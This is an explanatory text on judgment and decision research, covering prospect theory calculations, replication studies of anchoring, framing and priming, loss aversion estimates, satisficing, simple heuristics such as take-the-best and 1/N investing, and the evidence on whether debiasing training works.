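The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra dollar matter slightly less than the one before. The multiplier of 2.25 is the loss aversion coefficient, usually written λ, and it means that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The weight given to a probability p is

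w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

Take a gamble with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. On average it pays $25. Winning has a value of 150^0.88, or about 82.2, and losing has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −129.5. The weight for a probability of one half is 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss, so the gamble as a whole is worth

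0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5 ≈ −24.2

The result is negative, so the theory predicts that a typical person will turn the gamble down. With these formulas, the prize would have to be about $274 for the person to accept.

The numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts for a flat fee of $25. The students also chose whether to accept gambles with an even chance of losing $100 or winning a prize, while the experimenters varied the size of the prize. The median prize at which they accepted was $202, well below $274, so the formulas are only a rough summary of what they did. The raw choices show the theory's main pattern more plainly. These are the median sure amounts that the students treated as equal to a gamble:

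| Gamble | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Win $100 | gain of $14 | gain of $78 |
| Lose $100 | loss of $8 | loss of $84 |

People paid more than the average return for a small chance of a large gain, as lottery players do, and more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of a large loss, as insurance buyers do. When a gain was likely, they preferred a sure gain to a gamble, but when a loss was likely, they gambled to avoid it.

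Turning down the $150 gamble does not by itself break the rules of expected utility, since a person may value each extra dollar less the more money they have. But the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that, for small gambles, this explanation leads to the absurd conclusion that someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, whatever their wealth, would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. It is less clear whether loss aversion is an error. If a loss will hurt someone about twice as much as an equal gain will please them, giving losses extra weight serves their own aims. It becomes a mistake when people overestimate how long the pain will last, or refuse many small favourable gambles that together would almost certainly leave them better off.

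### Repeating the experiments

Most of the original experiments used fewer than 200 people, nearly all of them students. Since 2010, groups of laboratories have jointly repeated many well-known psychology experiments, using the same materials and thousands of participants. Their results are easiest to compare as an effect size, d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.8 large.

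The first large project of this kind, which Klein (2014), in *Many Labs Replication Project*, describes, ran 13 experiments on 36 samples totalling more than 6,000 people. A second, by Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. The results that bear on anchoring, framing and priming were:

| Finding | Original d | Replication d |
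|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, four different questions | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Framing of the disease problem | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Travelling for a discount | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Number in a product's name | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Sight of a flag and political views | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Sight of money and support for the social system | 0.80 | −0.02 |

The discount problem also comes from the 1981 paper. People said whether they would travel 20 minutes to save $5 when buying two items, one cheap and one expensive. In the original, 68% would travel to save on the cheap item and 29% to save on the expensive one, though the total bill was the same. In the replication, the figures were 49% and 32%.

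Anchoring came out stronger than in the original, and all 36 samples showed it on all four questions. These questions gave people a number that was clearly too high or too low, such as a bound on the height of Mount Everest, rather than a random number from a wheel of fortune. Participants might reasonably suspect that the experimenter chose such a number for a reason, in which case it would no longer be obviously irrelevant. *Many Labs 2* tested an irrelevant number. In the original study, people expected better American sales for a phone called the P97 than for one called the P17, but with 6,826 new participants the difference was less than one percentage point.

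Dan Schley and Evan Weingarten's meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, supports the same distinction. It found an average effect of 0.825 across 2,601 results, and the effect stayed large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version, reported weaker or absent effects when the anchor was a random number, measured something different from the quantity in question, or appeared only incidentally, which are the cases where anchoring most clearly breaks the norm.

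Anchoring's effect on what people will pay is also doubtful. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of prices and found that strong early results gave way to weaker and less consistent ones. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, offer a reason. They estimate that anchoring experiments routinely have less than a 30% chance of detecting the effect they test for. When that chance is 30%, the true effect is about 1.44 standard errors, but an estimate usually has to reach 1.96 to count as significant. Every significant estimate in the expected direction is therefore at least 36% too large, and on average about 80% too large. One study reported that an anchor raised bids by 31%, using a design with a 46% chance of detecting an effect. Li and colleagues raised that chance to 96% in their replication, which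 cut the expected exaggeration by a factor of seven.

An international team led by Ruggeri (2020) tested prospect theory by putting 17 of the 20 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The pooled answers matched the original results on 16 of the 17 questions, and on 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that Kahneman and Tversky had used to argue against expected utility. Within single countries, 81% of the results were significant in the original direction. However, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The choices were hypothetical, as in the original. The findings describe groups, and Ruggeri and colleagues mention another large study in which no individual showed all nine of the supposedly irrational patterns it tested.

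### The size of loss aversion

Economists used a loss aversion estimate of 2.25 in models of financial markets for decades, though it was a median from 25 students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, fairly close to 2.25, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. But the 2021 working paper version reports that the estimates vary widely and that the median is only 1.69, lower than the mean because a few very high values pull the mean up.

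An earlier meta-analysis by Lukasz Walasek and colleagues estimated λ at 1.31. They used only experiments that mixed gains and losses and had raw data available, and fitted the same model to each data set, for 19 estimates in all. If the other parameters stay the same, the gamble worked out above, an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, has a value of −16.5 when λ is 1.955, so the person refuses it. When λ is 1.31, the value is about 0.4, just enough for the person to accept.

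Loss aversion also varies widely between people. Jonathan Chapman, Erik Snowberg, Stephanie Wang and Colin Camerer measured it in representative samples of Americans and found that about half were not loss averse at all, compared with closer to a quarter in student samples. Loss aversion was more common among people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, which is surprising for something that textbooks list as a bias. Anyone trying to correct for loss aversion should first find out whether they have it, and whether it offsets overconfidence about winning.

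### Priming, and Kahneman's response

The last two rows of the replication table concern social priming, the idea that a slight cue can change people's behaviour without their noticing. Kahneman devoted much of a chapter of his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) to it and told readers that "disbelief is not an option". In the most famous example, students walked more slowly down a corridor after rearranging sentences that contained words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle".

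The walking study had about 30 participants in each of its two experiments. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it with 120 people, timed them with infrared sensors and found no effect. In a second experiment, participants walked more slowly only when the people running the sessions expected them to. Kahneman wrote an open letter that year warning priming researchers of a "train wreck" and urging them to replicate one another's work. In 2017, after Ulrich Schimmack and colleagues published a critical analysis of the chapter, he wrote that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". He acknowledged the irony that his first paper with Tversky had been about psychologists who trust small samples.

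Such failures are common in the social sciences. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated 26 online experiments from a leading journal. Fourteen replicated, and the average effect was 45% of the original size. In *Many Labs 2*, 15 of 28 findings replicated.

By that standard, the core of Tversky and Kahneman's work on estimates and choices has held up well. Anchoring replicates reliably when people first compare the quantity with a number an experimenter has set clearly too high or too low. Most of the choice patterns of prospect theory appeared in each of the 19 countries where researchers repeated the 1979 questions. Framing effects are real but about half as large as they first seemed, and ambiguous wording may explain part of the remaining effect. In most studies the average person is loss averse,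 weighing losses between 1.3 and 2 times as heavily as equal gains, but at least a large minority of the general population is not. The effects of cues that people barely notice have mostly failed to replicate.

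## The cost of calculation, and when simple rules do better

Even a person who could avoid all of these errors by calculating carefully would not always want to. Calculation takes time, and a simple rule sometimes predicts better even when there is plenty of time.

### When to stop looking

Suppose someone is looking for a flat, and each flat's value to them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of n flats is then worth n/(n+1) on average. Each viewing takes time and bus fares worth 0.02 on the same scale.

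| Flats viewed | Average value of the best | Gain from the last viewing | Value minus cost of viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.024 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.018 | 0.735 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.002 | 0.552 |

The sixth viewing adds about 0.024, which is more than it costs, but the seventh adds only 0.018, so the person should stop at six. Someone who views 20 flats will probably live in a better one, but the 14 extra viewings cost 0.28 and improve the result by less than 0.10 on average.

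The person can do better still by deciding after each viewing whether to continue. If the best flat so far is worth z, the next one beats it with probability 1 − z, and by (1 − z)/2 on average when it does. Another viewing therefore adds (1 − z)²/2 on average, which equals the cost of 0.02 when z is 0.8. As long as new flats keep coming up, the best policy is to take the first one worth at least 0.8. One flat in five is that good, so the search takes five viewings on average, and the flat chosen is worth 0.9 on average. Subtracting 0.10 for the viewings leaves 0.80, compared with 0.737 for always viewing six.

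The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this way of choosing satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that Simon set out in 1955 to replace the all-knowing chooser of economic theory with a standard that suits the information and computing power real organisms have. Few people looking for a flat could calculate the threshold of 0.8, because they don't know how the values are spread. But they can start with a rough threshold and lower it if no flat meets it.

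### Resource rationality

Thinking takes time and effort even when all the information is available. Reasoning exactly about 300 yes-or-no facts that may all affect one another can mean considering 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computers face this difficulty too. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) examines whether any efficient algorithm could do what the Bayesian norm requires, and reports that the problem can stay hard even with only two possible signals.

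The psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose a norm that includes the cost of thinking. Resource rationality means making the best use of limited time and computing power. For a method of thinking h, they define

value of h = E[u(result of using h)] − E[cost of using h]

The first term is the expected utility of the judgment or choice the method leads to. The second is the expected cost of the time and mental effort the method takes, measured by what the person could otherwise have done with them. The resource-rational method is the one with the highest value among those the person's brain can carry out. In the example of the flats, the first term was n/(n+1) and the second was 0.02n.

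Working out which method has the highest value is itself a calculation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths argue that people rarely have to do it, because evolution, learning and childhood development have already given them good methods for most situations. People can still make mistakes in new situations, and Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's methods to be perfectly resource-rational.

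The formula favours careful thought over quick methods when accuracy matters enough and careful thought improves it enough. In Lieder and Griffiths's example, spending thousands of hours on astrophysics can be resource-rational for someone who values advancing human knowledge above everything else.

### Deriving anchoring from the cost of thinking

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by saying that people start from a number and adjust too little. When Americans estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, for example, they often start from its boiling point at sea level and adjust downwards. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder (2017) argues that stopping the adjustment early can be the best policy.

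In Lieder's model, the person repeatedly considers a small random change to the current estimate. If the new value seems more probable than the old one, the person adopts it. If it seems less probable, the person adopts it only some of the time, with a probability equal to the new value's probability divided by the old one's. After enough steps the estimate depends only on the person's beliefs, and the starting point no longer matters. But each step takes time, and each brings a smaller improvement than the one before. On average, the gap that remains is roughly

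gap after t steps = starting gap × r^t

where r is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone's knowledge points to a boiling point of 70°C on Everest, the starting point is 100°C, and r is 0.8. This person would accept 2 degrees of extra error to save the time of one step. The first step closes 6 degrees of the gap, the fifth about 2.5 and the sixth slightly less than 2. The best choice is therefore to stop after five steps, when the average estimate is still about 80°C. If accuracy mattered four times as much, twelve steps would be worth taking and the average estimate would be about 72°C. In both cases the best policy leaves a bias towards the anchor.

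The model implies that people should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher, and more when the penalty for errors is higher. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested this in two experiments and found both effects, whether people came up with the anchor themselves or the experimenter provided it. This supports the idea that people trade accuracy against time when they adjust. The model does less to explain why anyone would start from an irrelevant number, such as one from a wheel of fortune.

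### Can the theory fit any behaviour?

To apply the theory, a researcher assumes a goal and a set of mental limits, works out the best method within those limits, and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher may revise the assumed limits and try again. With enough revisions, almost any behaviour can look optimal. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities they have been told. They may be choosing as well as possible based on a distorted impression of the probabilities, or choosing badly despite an accurate one, and it may be impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

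Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers must base the assumed limits on evidence or test them. They describe resource rationality as a way of building models, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In the measurements they report, people fall somewhat short. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and their planning steps matched the optimal ones about 55% of the time. Some errors come from thinking too much. In simple visual judgments, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, people tend to gather more evidence than is worth the time.

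*A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) accepts that nothing could refute the general assumption that people do the best they can within their limits, because anything that impairs performance can be counted as a limit. It defends the method on other grounds. A single clear violation of Bayes' rule refutes the claim that people are ideal reasoners, but no run of correct answers can refute the claim that they are not, because they might fail on the next, harder problem. In general, a theory with fewer limits is easier to refute than one that adds more to the same list. Researchers who start with few limits and add one only when the data require it will therefore reach the truth eventually, if the question has been set up in the right way.

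That is a good reason for psychologists to use the method, but it doesn't show people which of their own biases to keep. Lieder and Griffiths, for instance, assume that the mind's basic operations include counting and recalling memories but not applying Bayes' theorem. A bias may be the best a person can do under that limit and still be worth correcting, because the person can learn the theorem or use a calculator.

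### Why a simple rule can predict better

The second reason for not calculating everything has nothing to do with the cost of thinking. When a method has to predict a new observation, its average squared error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias and variance mean the same as in the disease test example. Noise is the variation in the new observation that no method could predict.

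Suppose a teacher knows the class average and wants to predict a student's next test score from the last four. The student's true average is 4 points above the class average, and the student's scores vary around that true average with a standard deviation of 10. The table compares three predictions.

| Prediction | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's average on the last four tests | 0 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
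| The class average | 16 | 0 | 100 | 116 |
| 39% the student's average, 61% the class average | 6 | 4 | 100 | 110 |

The class average ignores everything the teacher knows about this student, yet it predicts better than the student's own average, because an average of four scores is so unreliable. Thinking harder about the four scores would not help, since the problem is too little data. With ten past tests, the variance of the student's own average would fall to 10, and that average would predict better than the class average.

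The mixture is more accurate than either estimate alone. Statisticians use the term regularisation for methods like this, which pull an estimate towards a simple default. The best weight depends on how unreliable the data are and how much students differ from the class average, so a teacher who guesses the weight badly may lose the advantage.

### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a simple rule called take-the-best in 1996. It is for deciding which of two options scores higher on something that cannot be observed directly, using several clues, or cues. The validity of a cue is how often it points to the right option when it distinguishes between the two. The rule has three steps:

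1. Look at the cue with the highest validity.
2. If it favours one option, choose that option and ignore all the other cues.
3. If it does not, go to the next most valid cue and repeat.

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, used problems of this kind, in which four experts predicted whether each of two stocks would do well (+) or badly (−). This was one of them:

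| Expert | Past predictions that were right | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 of 100 | + | + |
| 2 | 79 of 100 | − | + |
| 3 | 73 of 100 | + | − |
| 4 | 63 of 100 | + | − |

Expert 1 rates both stocks the same, so take-the-best moves on to Expert 2, who favours B. The rule chooses B without consulting Experts 3 and 4. A Bayesian calculation uses all four experts. Expert 2's record gives odds of 79 to 21, or about 3.8 to 1, for B. Experts 3 and 4 give odds of 2.7 to 1 and 1.7 to 1 for A, which multiply to 4.6 to 1 if the experts' errors are independent. Dividing 4.6 by 3.8 gives odds of 1.2 to 1 for A, or a probability of about 55%.

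Take-the-best is wrong here, though not by much. It differs from the Bayesian answer only when the later cues together outweigh the first one that distinguishes the options. The Bayesian answer assumes that the validities are known and the experts are independent. In real problems a person has to estimate the validities from past cases, and the cues often overlap. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for combining cues, estimates how they overlap and gives each a weight. With few past cases those weights are unreliable, while take-the-best only has to rank the cues.

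In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared regression with take-the-best on 20 real problems, such as judging which of two cities has more people. On the data used to set up the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. One would expect this pattern because take-the-best has more bias and less variance than regression.

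Ordinary regression was a weak comparison, however, because it does nothing to limit variance. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that take-the-best, and the rule of counting the cues in favour of each option, are extreme cases of Bayesian regression, which starts from a prior about the weights. With a very weak prior it behaves like ordinary regression, and with an infinitely strong prior of the right kind it gives the same answers as the corresponding simple rule. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in all their simulations. Giving less weight to unreliable information was better than ignoring it, just as the mixture was better than the class average.

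### Dividing money equally

The same dispute arises in investment. Harry Markowitz's mean-variance method, published in 1952, finds the mix of assets with the best trade-off between average return and variability. For 50 funds, the investor has to estimate 50 average returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances, which measure how each pair of funds moves together. A much simpler rule, 1/N, splits the money equally among the N funds and requires no estimates.

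Estimation errors are especially harmful here because the method favours funds whose past returns were high by luck. Suppose 25 funds move independently, each with a true average return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%. Over ten years, the standard error of each fund's average return is 20/√10, or 6.3 percentage points. The luckiest fund will typically show an average return of about 20%, and an investor who trusts the estimates will put far too much money into it.

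DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 versions of the optimising approach on seven sets of market data. They tested each method on returns it had not used for its estimates. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N in return for the risk taken, value to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading required. In simulations based on the American stock market, mean-variance methods needed about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Gigerenzer's remark that investors would need 500 years of data comes from the second figure. Collins quotes the remark in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, then warns that the academic research is messier than the story.

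Some of the 14 methods were already designed to reduce estimation error, so this was a harder test of 1/N than a comparison with ordinary regression. But better methods followed. In the same year DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, with Francisco Nogales, limited how large the shares in a portfolio could become, which often gave a better return for the risk than 1/N. In 2011 Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou found that mixing 1/N with optimised portfolios usually beat 1/N alone. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the original comparison had put optimisation at a disadvantage by letting it choose extremely risky portfolios.

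These successes may depend on which data the researchers chose, so Bowei Li compared 1/N with 13 rules that their inventors said were better, using many datasets instead of a few. The research supports the advice that an investor with little data should start from equal shares and move away from them cautiously. It does not support equal shares for every set of options. For example, it would be a mistake to split savings equally between an index fund and lottery tickets.

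### Whether people use these rules

A rule may predict well even if people don't follow it. Forst and Glöckner gave 128 people 60 problems like the one about the two stocks. They told about half to decide quickly and spontaneously, and the rest to take their time and think consciously. They looked for the model that best matched each person's choices, decision times and stated confidence. Choices alone would not have distinguished the models well, since take-the-best predicted 87% of them and the most successful model predicted 93%.

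Take-the-best or simple counting was the best fit for only 13% of the participants, and a weighted sum of all the cues was the best fit for another 28%. The remaining 59% best fitted a network model, in which all the cues influence one another at once and largely automatically until one option wins. The instructions did not significantly change these shares. People who had to decide quickly took 5.6 seconds on average and agreed with the Bayesian answer 87% of the time, while those who deliberated took 9.2 seconds and agreed 91% of the time. Extra thought helped a little here, but in some other experiments it made choices worse.

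So people can combine several pieces of information in a few seconds, which weakens the argument that they must ignore some of it to save effort. But these participants could see all the cues for free. In earlier experiments, Arndt Bröder found that more people used take-the-best when they had to pay for each cue or recall the cues from memory.

Evidence also suggests that people divide money equally among investment funds, and that this can serve them badly. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found in 2001 that employees whose pension plans offered more stock funds put more of their savings into stocks. Anyone who splits their money equally among the funds offered lets whoever chose those funds determine how much risk they take.

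## Whether debiasing works

Simple rules can work well, but a doctor gains nothing by overlooking how rare a disease is. Psychologists have tried to remove such errors since the 1970s, and the early results were discouraging.

The American psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reviewed attempts to reduce biases in 1982. Much of the research dealt with overconfidence and hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe, once they know how something turned out, that they would have predicted it. Fischhoff distinguished four levels of effort: telling people about a bias, telling them which way it pushes their answers, giving them feedback on their own answers, and giving them a long course of feedback and coaching. Telling people about a bias did very little.

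Longer training helped more. In a 1980 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions, estimated how likely each answer was to be right, and then saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy. The match between the two improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several similar tasks and not at all to two others.

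### Warnings, incentives and the bias blind spot

If people know how to reason well but don't bother, a reminder or a payment should be enough. Isler and Yilmaz (2022) tested several such methods in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, an experiment with 3,667 adults in Britain. Participants answered five questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. One was a version of the Linda problem. Another asked for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 pence. Many people think of 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20.

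About 200 people received each kind of help. The table compares their scores with those of 407 people who received none.

| Help | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|
| A forced wait of 10 or 20 seconds before answering | about 0 |
| An instruction to rely on reason, not emotion | 0.01 |
| £0.20 for each correct answer | 0.18 |
| Having to explain each answer in writing | 0.19 |
| Short training: three practice questions with the correct answers | 0.31 |
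| Longer training: the same questions, with explanations and a written summary | 0.58 |

The longer training added less than six minutes to the study and raised the average score from 2.2 to 3.2 out of 5. But people took the test immediately afterwards, and every question came with a reminder to reconsider their first answer.

Larger payments don't seem to help much more. Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to several classic problems, including one on base rates and one on anchoring. The students took 40% longer to answer but did little or no better. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) suggest a reason in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, which is that money makes people try harder, and this helps if they already have the right method but may otherwise lead them to apply the wrong one more diligently.

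Another weakness of warnings is that most people think they apply to someone else. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues measured it in *Bias Blind Spot* (2015) by describing 14 biases and asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they and the average American showed each one. A person's score is the rating they gave the average American minus the rating they gave themselves, averaged over the 14 biases. If a group of ordinary people judged themselves accurately, their scores should average about zero. But only one of the 661 people in the study thought they were more biased than average, according to JBHE's *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (2015). The size of a person's blind spot was unrelated to their intelligence or to how biased their judgments actually were.

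The usual explanation is that people judge others by what they do but judge themselves by looking inward. A biased judgment feels like a plain impression of the facts, and the process that produced it is hidden, so even people who honestly examine their own thinking for bias find none. Learning about biases doesn't fix this, and some people use what they learn mainly against other people's arguments.

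People with a large bias blind spot were the most likely to ignore advice and the least likely to learn from debiasing training, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers worked.

### Considering the opposite and learning statistics

Advice works better when it tells people exactly what to do. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston studied confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to judge it more generously. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite results on whether it deters murder. People in this situation usually think the study on their own side is better, and become more certain of their view. Telling them to be as objective as possible changed nothing. The bias disappeared when the researchers told people to ask themselves, at each step, whether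 they would have judged the study the same way if its result had been the opposite.

This technique, which psychologists call considering the opposite, also reduces anchoring. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low suggested price. When the experts first had to think of arguments against the suggested price, the gap between the two groups' valuations shrank by about two thirds.

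Considering alternative outcomes can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that listing two ways an event could have turned out differently reduced hindsight bias, while trying to list ten increased it. Ten are hard to find, and people seem to rely on the availability heuristic, taking the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have turned out differently.

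Considering the opposite doesn't help someone who doesn't know the relevant rule, such as that small samples vary more than large ones. Statistics courses and graduate training in psychology or medicine make people more likely to apply statistical rules to everyday problems. But people may apply a rule less well outside the subject in which they learned it. Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers with examples from one of two subjects and tested them on both. Immediately afterwards, people did equally well on both subjects. Two weeks later, they did better on the subject their examples had come from.

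Aczel and colleagues gave 100 Hungarian students a three-hour session on ten biases and compared them with 54 untrained students. For some of the biases, the students only heard an explanation with examples and advice. For the rest, they first had to work out what several different stories had in common, so that they would learn the underlying pattern rather than the details of one story. Four weeks later, the students answered new questions. On a combined score for four statistical errors, including base-rate neglect and trust in small samples, those who had compared stories did better than the untrained students, but those who had only heard explanations did not. Neither method produced a detectable improvement on framing, anchoring, overconfidence or the sunk cost fallacy (sticking with something because of money or effort already spent on it).

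The study could easily have missed real benefits, because with about 50 people in each group it had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect size of 0.3.

### Practice with feedback

After American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a presidential commission reported that analysts had discounted evidence against what they already believed. An American government agency that funds intelligence research later paid for computer games designed to reduce six biases that affect analysts' work. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two of the games with two instructional videos.

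In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes judgments along the way, such as why a character behaved in a certain way. At the end of each level, the game explains the biases, shows the player how strongly they exhibited each one, and gives more practice with immediate feedback. The game takes about an hour and covers all four of Fischhoff's levels. The videos last half an hour and explain the same biases with acted examples and advice, but viewers get no practice or feedback.

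The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better. The second covered anchoring, representativeness and social projection, the assumption that other people think and feel as we do. The researchers randomly assigned people to the game or the video, and scored them from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (all answers biased) before the training, just after it, and 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second. In all, 481 people completed the training and 388 completed the final test.

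| Training | Fall in bias score just after | Fall 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% (d = 1.68) | 35% (d = 1.11) |
| First experiment, video | 19% (d = 0.69) | 20% (d = 0.66) |
| Second experiment, game | 32% (d = 1.74) | 24% (d = 1.16) |
| Second experiment, video | 26% (d = 1.75) | 19% (d = 1.07) |

The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart, and the videos improved this more than the games did. In the first experiment, average knowledge scores rose from 35 to 69 after the video and from 36 to 59 after the game. But the game reduced biased answers far more, so recognising a bias and avoiding it are evidently different skills.

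These effect sizes are very large, but they compare people with their own earlier scores, and neither experiment had an untrained group. People may do better on a second test because they have taken the first. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes another team's trial that checked for this by showing some people a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later those people were also less biased, though they had improved less than people who had played a game. Practice at the test probably explains part of the improvement in the table, but how much is unknown. Korteling and colleagues also dismiss the anchoring results because answers to the different anchoring questions agreed too poorly to measure a single tendency.

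### The average of 54 trials

A single successful programme may owe its success to luck or to an easy test, so the average over many randomised trials is a better guide. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) provide the largest one for students in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. They found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Their main analysis combined 160 results from 41 of the trials and compared how often trained and untrained students committed biases. Training helped, with an average effect size g of 0.26 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.39. (g is d with a small correction for sample size.)

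Suppose half of untrained students make a certain error. With an effect of 0.26, about 40% of trained students would still make it. In a class of 100, the training would prevent the error in about ten students, while 40 would make it anyway and 50 would have avoided it without help. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to about 44% and 35% of trained students making the error. The average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, where 50% would mean no effect.

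Overconfidence was relatively easy to reduce, according to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), probably because people rarely get clear feedback on their confidence in ordinary life and respond when they do. Confirmation bias and representativeness, the heuristic behind the Linda problem, were hard to overcome. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, by members of the review team, reports that students could understand confirmation bias perfectly well and still look for evidence that suited them. It also reports that games worked better than lectures, and that teaching several biases together worked better than teaching them one at a time. Michael Noetel, the review's senior author, told EducationHQ in *National curriculum's omission of cognitive biases a surprising oversight* that the traditional lecture was almost the worst case, because students in the audience make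 no judgments and get no feedback.

The games had seemed to reduce both representativeness and confirmation bias a great deal. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two papers made different comparisons. Morewedge and colleagues compared people's scores with their own starting scores, which includes any gain from repeating the test, while the review compared trained students with untrained ones. The review also covers many kinds of teaching, much of it weaker than an hour of tailored practice.

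Even the figure of 0.26 may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws such as poor randomisation or too many people dropping out distorted the result. They also found some sign of publication bias. One flaw is hard to avoid in this field because researchers can't hide from students that they have been trained, as a drug trial can hide whether a pill contains the drug. A student who has just learned about anchoring and then meets a question containing a suspicious number can guess what the researcher wants.

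### Why transfer is hard

Real decisions don't come with a hint about which rule applies. A manager choosing between two suppliers has to notice that the choice involves base rates or sunk costs, remember the right rule, and then apply it. Someone who knows the rule well can still fail to notice that it applies. Weather forecasters, for example, give accurate probabilities of rain but are overconfident when they answer general knowledge questions. Doctors choose differently between the same two treatments depending on whether they read survival rates or death rates.

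Training transfers when it improves people's performance on problems and in settings different from those of the training. Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that measured either behaviour in a realistic setting where people did not know they were being tested for bias, or bias at least two weeks after the training. They found only 12, and only one met the strict standard for transfer. Eleven of the 12 tested training by game or video, mostly on the same six biases of interest to intelligence agencies. The effects often lasted 8 to 12 weeks, but Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that training substantially improves decisions in real life.

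*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) was the exception. In the study, 290 graduate students had a single session of training against confirmation bias, using the game about the missing neighbour. They also had to solve a business case for their programme, with no sign that it was connected to the training. Because of the timetable, some solved it after the training and some before.

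The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after launching in unusually cold weather. A racing team whose engine sometimes fails must decide whether to race on a cold day. The temperatures on the days when the engine failed show no clear pattern, but the races without a failure all took place in warmer weather, so a student who looks at both can see that cold is dangerous. Trained students were 19% less likely to choose to race, the inferior answer. The effect was as strong in students who solved the case 43 days or more after the training as in those who solved it after 11 days, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*.

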